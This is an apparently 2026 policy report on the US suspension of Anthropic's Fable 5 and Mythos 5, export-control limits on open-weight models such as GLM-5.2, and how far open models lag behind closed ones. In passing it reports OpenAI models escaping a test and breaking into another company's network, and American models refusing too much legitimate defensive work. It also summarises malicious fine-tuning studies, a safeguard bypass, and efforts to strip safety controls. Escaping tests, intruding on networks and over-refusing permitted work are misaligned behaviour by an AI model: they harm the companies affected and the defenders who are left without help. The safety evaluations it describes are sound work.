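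The government could reply that customers can extract the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that giving a foreign person in the United States ordinary compiled software does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) also considers the argument that some answers, such as those that enable a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. This argument could justify a ban on dangerous answers. It could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards worked.

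Rozenshtein regards the weights as the clearest case for export control. But a closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so controlling their export would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff. Because Anthropic kept the weights to itself, it was able to shut off access within hours, but for the same reason it was doubtful that the law required Anthropic to do so.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Legion said that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, that it had built its platform on the model, and that the order went beyond the department's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in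 Law360*. No court therefore ruled on its claims. The new rule on remote access in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) concerns chips and servers, so whether access to a model is an export remains unsettled.

### The same levers on GLM-5.2

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's order, and published the weights on 16 June. The files total 1.51 terabytes, and by 17 June nine providers were offering the model through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and advertised "no regional limits" on the model card (Hugging Face, *GLM 5.2 FP8*).

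If the Commerce Department had also wanted to restrict GLM-5.2 and had found a legal basis, it could have given orders to American companies that host the model. It could not have stopped people from using their own copies.

| Lever | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 on an American host | GLM-5.2 on a holder's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Anthropic switched both off worldwide | The host could stop serving it | The copy goes on working |
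| Patch | Anthropic added a classifier for all Fable 5 users | The host could add one for its own customers | The holder decides whether to use a patch |
| Readmit selected users | More than 100 institutions got Mythos 5 back | The host could serve approved customers only | The holder never lost access |
| End the suspension | Lutnick did so after Anthropic made commitments | The host could resume service | There is nothing to end |

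An order to American hosts would still have had some effect. NVIDIA, for example, offers GLM-5.2 as a trial service, and few people own machines that can run a model that large. But customers could have moved to a host abroad. The department could also have told Hugging Face, an American company, to take the weights down, but The Decoder reports that they were also on ModelScope, a Chinese site.

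Patching would have been harder still. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which SemiAnalysis lists with its own settings and licence status, but that does not change existing copies of GLM-5.2. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

Lutnick could readmit trusted partners to Mythos 5 because everyone else was still shut out. An American host of GLM-5.2 could check its customers in the same way, but those it turned away could get the model elsewhere. The suspension also gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic wanted its models back on the market and made commitments about future releases before Lutnick lifted the order. An order that left most copies of GLM-5.2 running would have given Z.ai much less reason to make concessions.

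GLM-5.2 was also beyond American control because Z.ai is a Chinese company. If an American company had published it, the department could have pressed that company for promises about its next model. Until 16 June, the Chinese government could have ordered Z.ai to keep the weights private.

### Did the government use its power well?

The suspension worked quickly, but it was imprecise. The order concerned foreign persons, yet Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access for two weeks, and those abroad lost it for longer. A developer that verified its customers' identities could have carried out a narrower order, so the imprecision came partly from how Anthropic sold access.

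The procedure is harder to defend. iTnews quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but officials haven't published that evaluation. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so has an interest in the matter, points out that the final letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and gives companies no right to a hearing or an appeal.

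There is a reasonable case for acting first when the danger may be serious and the action is easy to reverse. A government that wrongly suspends a closed model can lift the suspension. Lutnick's department also pointed to how quickly it had settled the matter. However, the public evidence suggests that Amazon had found a minor bypass, and without the government's assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether it had a better reason for the order.

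Kessler also told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. This threat is credible against an American developer with a closed model but much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its weights, so the government may put the most pressure on the models that are easiest to control.

In a US Senate letter (2026), five Democrats warned that unpredictable restrictions of this kind could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. The incident shows that strict safeguards can drive defenders to open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence about the suspension, which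 had ended by then.

The suspension could not contain the abilities in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 was already available to download and could write the same code. There was more to contain in Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. R Street doubts that even these abilities will stay contained for long. It reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of the earlier Mythos model by running older open-weight models on the same code. Their task was probably easier than finding the flaws for the first time, since they knew which code was worth searching.

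Suspending a closed model can delay the spread of an ability that no open-weight model yet has, but only until one gains that ability. Twenty-seven days after Lutnick lifted the order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which can sometimes complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

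## Which near-frontier models have been released with open weights?

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 belong to a series of large open-weight releases that began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Each release trailed the best closed model at launch, but usually not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that several flagship releases were about two to six months behind.

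| Weights published | Model | Developer | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 405 billion |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion, 37 billion active |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion, 37 billion active |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba (China) | 235 billion, 22 billion active |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | About 120 billion |
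| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | About 750 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion, 42 billion active |
| October 2026 | Beam | Reflection AI (US) | 501 billion |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1 trillion |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | About the same as Kimi K3 |
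| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active |

Most of the newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation, but running one still requires enough memory for all the weights.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The model's weights had been available to download for about a week when the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its training compute is well below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California and New York later chose.

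Before release, Meta tested whether the model helped volunteers plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and reported no significant benefit. It published the weights under its own licence, with the limit for very large companies and the list of forbidden uses described earlier.

At two bytes per weight, the model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight of the 80-gigabyte AI chips common at the time. Storing each weight in one byte loses some precision but halves the memory needed, so a single server can run the model. A university or medium-sized company could afford such a server, but few individuals could.

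Llama 3.1 405B is now mainly of historical interest, since much smaller models outperform it. But it was an early example of a developer exceeding a compute threshold and still publishing the weights. Meta remained accountable, but no regulator could have forced a recall of the model once its weights were public.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 five months later. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the base versions of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which had not yet been trained as assistants. V3 did better on most tests, especially in mathematics and programming, although it uses about an eleventh as many weights for each token.

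Anyone can estimate V3's training compute from two published numbers. The usual formula, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active weights, because the others do no work on that token.

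V3 has 37 billion active weights, and *LLMs4All* (2025) gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using all 671 billion weights would wrongly put V3 at 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

Two checks suggest that the estimate is about right. First, *AdditiveLLM* (2025) reports 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3. With that figure, the same formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 above. Second, DeepSeek reports needing 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million in all, which is 54 days on the 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips it used. The estimate therefore implies about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is realistic for an H800.

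The EU's presumption therefore would not cover V3, although V3 outperformed a model that used more than eleven times as much computation. The Commission could still place such a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, but it would have to assess the model and decide to do so. The formula leaves out later training and failed experiments, as does the often-quoted cost of $5.6 million, which covers only the final training run. Even so, V3's cost was far below the $100 million threshold in the original version of New York's RAISE Act.

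DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek built it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training program rewards those that work. Like OpenAI's closed model o1, R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and *LLMs4All* rates the two as equal in reasoning. To pass 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much computation for this extra training as for all of V3's training. That is very unlikely, because *LLMs4All* describes R1's training costs as much lower than o1's.

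DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

For a Western regulator, two parts of the premise did not hold for R1, because its weights were public and its developer was in China. Llama's weights were also public, but a Western regulator could enforce rules against its developer.

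### Qwen

Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models, from small ones that run on a phone to large ones that need a server. The Qwen3 family came out in April 2025, and Qwen uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The largest model in that release has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each.

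*UberWeb* reports that Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained the largest one on the same amount, the training took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU threshold.

In September 2025, however, Alibaba released a bigger model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. The Qwen family therefore includes both open-weight and closed models, and a rule that classed whole companies as "open" or "closed" would misclassify some of them.

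### How dangerous could a hostile user make gpt-oss?

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip with its weights stored in about half a byte each.

Users can retrain an open-weight model, so the usual practice of testing a model as the developer intends to release it is not enough. To simulate a hostile user, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then measured how capable it became. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

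For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained the model as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a system to find hidden text. They then compared these versions with other open-weight and closed-weight models.

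The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework that calls for special safeguards, in both areas. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues did not consider this a substantial advance. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, but it did not release the retrained versions.

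This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because it addresses the main objection to open weights and because OpenAI probably had better training tools than most attackers.

OpenAI's study also has limits. It covers biology and hacking, but a model could be dangerous in other ways, such as in large-scale fraud. Capture-the-flag challenges are also simpler than attacks on real networks. More importantly, OpenAI measured what its own researchers could achieve with the methods of 2025. Because the weights are public, people can apply later methods to them or combine the model with better tools.

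The comparison with other open-weight models is reasonable, but it has a different weakness. It measures how much a release adds to what people can already download, so if each developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk rises a great deal. A fixed threshold such as High prevents this, as long as developers don't move it.

### Chinese releases in 2026

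Chinese developers published most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. DeepSeek published its V4 series, including the V4-Pro that AISI tested for hacking, and later V4.1-Flash. Z.ai published GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

GLM-5.2's files total 1.51 terabytes, or about 750 billion weights at two bytes each. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights, but Moonshot stores each one in less space, so its files are only slightly larger. Holding K3's weights in memory takes at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model takes additional memory.

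The licences have become stricter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but Lambert reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies with more than 10 billion dollars in revenue. Kimi K3's licence requires the biggest products built on the model to display its name, in addition to the separate agreement for large hosting companies. Lambert notes that most such terms have not been tested in court and that rules about displaying names have rarely lasted.

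Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a service from 23 October. It also released the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Raschka dates that release to 4 November. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. A developer can therefore improve an open-weight model considerably without training a new one from scratch, and others with the weights and enough computing power can try the same. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis when K3.1 Pro appeared.

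Moonshot also took an unusual precaution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
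|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot met its own standard, because the released model scored below V4.1-Flash, which was already available. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because programming skill carries over to hacking. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing skills by training the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

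Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after opening the service, and those of K3 after eleven days. Outside testers could use this time to examine a model while its developer can still withhold the weights. But it is short for a thorough evaluation, and Moonshot had already promised a release date.

### American and European releases in late 2026

Few American companies released large open-weight models in the year after gpt-oss, but four Western developers did so between mid-October and the start of December 2026.

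Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the first of these on 15 October. The model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had previously kept closed, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, tested it against its framework for the most severe risks, and reported that it met the framework's thresholds for release. Detailed results came out with the weights, but the full evaluation report was still to follow, so outsiders could not read it in time to affect the decision.

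Muse Spark Open also needs less specialised hardware than its size suggests. Two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can together hold the model. They are expensive, but a small business can buy them in a shop and run the model in its office, where no hosting company sees how the business uses it. Regulators therefore cannot count on large models staying in data centres.

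Reflection AI, an American start-up, published Beam the next day. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, by the companies' own scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company first trained the model for three more weeks, which improved its scores in programming and cyber defence.

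Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, is the newest near-frontier model with open weights. Amazon (2026) compares it with other models on twelve tests, mostly of programming. Ergo beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on eleven, so Meta's model was the most capable American open-weight model for less than seven weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight, and three of the four tests that Ergo won were Amazon's private tests.

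KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.1 trillion weights and describes its licence as fairly generous but not open source. Amazon's Hugging Face page shows only 598 billion, probably because the files pack two small weights into each byte and the site counts each pair once. If so, Ergo is roughly 600 gigabytes and fits on one large server.

The formula used for V3 can also help estimate which laws might cover these models. With 55 billion active weights, Ergo would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion training tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Muse Spark Open would need about 40 trillion. Either could plausibly be above the threshold, especially once later training is included. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, Amazon would have needed to train Ergo on about 300 trillion tokens or do an enormous amount of later training. Ergo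 is therefore probably not a frontier model under SB 53, even though it is the best open-weight model from an American company.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) links Meta's release to the exemption for open-source models in Article 53 of the EU AI Act. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open's licence, like Kimi K3's, requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement, so the model probably does not qualify. Glimmer, a much smaller model that Meta published in August under Apache 2.0, is more likely to qualify.

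All four developers are answerable to a Western government, so for these models only the "unpublished" part of the premise has clearly failed.

### Why developers publish their weights

Publishing a model's weights gives away something that can cost many millions of dollars to make, but it can still make commercial sense. Lambert mentions an old software industry strategy of making the products people use alongside your own as cheap as possible. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its servers. Amazon designed Ergo together with one of its own chips, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

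Free weights also help a little-known developer find users. Other companies host the model, adapt it and build products on it, at no cost to the developer. Marshall reports that many American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models because they cost less.

Trust is a related motive, particularly for Chinese developers. A European bank might refuse to send its customers' data to a server in Beijing but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The bank also wouldn't have to worry that the developer or a government would cut off the service, as happened to foreign users of Fable 5 in June. American developers now make a similar offer. Amazon reports that customers asked for open weights because they want control over their AI, and Mzekandaba adds that they particularly wanted an American provider. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model,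 Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection's chief executive argues open weights are the only way to own intelligence.

A shortage of chips may give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights. American export controls limit their access to the best chips, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned ones. A company that cannot serve customers around the world from its own data centres can let foreign hosts do it. Moonshot's licence fits this explanation well, because it requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement, which can earn Moonshot money from chips it doesn't own. However, developers with plenty of chips publish weights too, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation.

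Some motives for releasing open weights are political or scientific. Alexandr Wang of Meta expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the United States to be the centre of their development, according to Kitson. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. Lambert builds open models partly to promote safety and long-term innovation and to share the benefits of AI widely. Other supporters mentioned in the lecture want to keep power over AI out of the hands of a few.

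### Why some keep their best model closed

Meta was the best-known advocate of open weights in the Llama years, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the October open-weights release as a change of direction. The change was only partial, because Meta had just launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

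The security argument is consistent with Meta's earlier promise to hold back dangerous models. But Meta has not published performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't judge whether it is dangerous enough to justify withholding the weights. Meta also has an obvious commercial reason to keep them closed. Once weights are public, other hosts can offer the same model, and the developer can no longer charge much more than they do. That matters most for a company's best model, for which customers will pay extra.

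OpenAI similarly published gpt-oss but kept the stronger o3 closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. In a ranking from 1 September in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models hold the first four places and open-weight models the next four. Part of that gap comes from developers' decisions about which models to publish and when. Meta, for example, could have published Muse Spark 1.2 earlier, or published Muse Wonder instead. Moonshot published both K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launch, so the best model it offers as a service is also available to download.

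## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Much of that range comes from the choice of test. Developers' own figures and public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give shorter lags than tests that developers have not seen.

### Calculating the lag

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date D, and the model scores S on some test. Let T(S) be the first date on which a closed model scored S or more. Then:

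lag = D − T(S)

Raschka applies this to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

D has to be the day the weights come out, not the day the developer launches the service. Counting from the service's launch would cut K3.1 Pro's lag to 52 days and Kimi K3's from 95 days to 84.

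The lag is shortest on the day a new best open-weight model is released, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and closed models had reached its level 93 days earlier. Averaging the lag over release days therefore gives a lower figure than averaging it over all days.

On this index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days. The American lag was thus about six months when the Chinese lag was about three. The Chinese lag matters more for what people can download, but the American lag applies to the open-weight developers that American regulators can most easily reach.

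### Epoch AI's estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI) so it can still compare models after older tests become too easy. It has twice used this index to estimate the average lag.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best score of any model over time with the best score of any open-weight model. Since January 2023, open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

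In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model released by then was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (interval 7 to 11).

The estimated lag depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead of the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass this test even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

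For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 five months earlier, so by the formula above K2.6 was at least five months behind. Under the looser rule, K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten its lag.

The gap in points gives a rough check on the estimates in months. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12). This is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline estimate of four, which is probably somewhat low.

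The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the method changed and the first estimate was very uncertain. By 1 September 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on the same index, or a little over four months by the same conversion.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train a model on similar tasks, and the questions themselves can end up in the training data. Testers keep the questions in a private benchmark secret, so a high score on one is better evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar work.

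In a comparison using nine public and eight private benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The comparison measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, usually at steps of five percentage points, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

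Tests of single models suggest the same conclusion. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and compared the results with DeepSeek's own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly evaluated GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) instead takes its scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines mostly well-known tests.

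| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model it roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

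CAISI is an American government body and might like to see American models ahead, but it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the longer lag.

GLM-5.2 scored within a few points of the best closed models on most public tests of mathematics and science, but it was much further behind on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. It scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

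Tuning to public tests is probably only part of the reason. Most leading models now score above 95% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. Closed models also lead on some public tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the closed Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. Tuning and overly easy tests both make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

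Other errors make the measured gap longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through an outside host, and mistakes in the host's setup can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The estimate of eight to ten months from private tests may therefore be somewhat high. CAISI ran the models itself and found a gap of six to eight months, which is probably a better guide to how open-weight models perform on unfamiliar work.

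### What an average hides

Kimi K3 was ahead of closed models in some kinds of work and well behind in others. Mozilla reports that it debuted in first place in a ranking of website-building skill, based on developers' votes between unlabelled results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. In professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

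Open-weight models are also weaker on long documents. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in hacking.

A single average thus overstates the lag for building websites and understates it for reading long documents. This matters for regulation because a dangerous ability may depend on a skill in which open-weight models are unusually strong or weak. The scores in Mozilla's comparison of skills are also less exact than they look, because developers ran most of the tests themselves.

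### Today's best models and unreleased ones

A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability, because closed models improve quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the next day. CAISI scored them at 1260 and 800 on a scale borrowed from the statistics of school exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ together. The chance of success is

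p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On the published scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. If V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The lag measures the time since a closed model reached the open-weight model's score, so it doesn't show the current difference in scores. On 3 December 2026, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and the open-weight model K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can calculate the lag for a score of 368 until an open-weight model reaches it. This doesn't bias the estimate of the lag, but it can lead readers to underestimate how far ahead the best closed models are.

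The estimated lag is too short because it leaves out models that closed developers have not released. A developer can have a model for months before outsiders can test it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after training ended. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days from then for Fable 5.

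How much of the closed developer's release delay to add depends on the question. A comparison of the companies' technical progress should subtract the open-weight developers' delay, since they also spend time preparing a release. The time an ability exists only in closed models includes the closed developer's whole delay, because it runs from the day that developer has the ability to the day the public can download a model that matches it.

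### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of AI, as rivals work out a leader's methods, partly through distillation. They divide recent AI history into three eras, choose benchmarks that suited the models of each era, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. In the first era, open-weight models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, which is about AI agents, Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

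The result rests on only three eras and depends on which closed model is used. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 is used for the comparison, the time to catch up has fallen by less than a third since the second era.

Other trends depend on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the lag can appear to shrink when measured from V3 and grow when measured from R1. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found using outside data that the gap had narrowed over two years to between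 four and eight months.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Doubleword, 2026) fitted a straight line to open models' past lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and predicted that the lag would reach zero around that date. The forecast failed, because by Raschka's count open models were still 93 days behind on 3 December, measured on Artificial Analysis's other index.

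Another projection, based on the length of tasks that models can handle, needs the same caution. METR measures task length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla calculates from METR's data that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Open-weight models therefore lag by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. Their task length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but a new generation of closed models could easily disrupt that trend, as o1-preview did in 2024.

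### How long does an ability stay closed?

These estimates support the relative claim that the best models are closed, although it hasn't held at all times or on every test. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B matched the closed frontier for about seven weeks in 2024. In August 2026, Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

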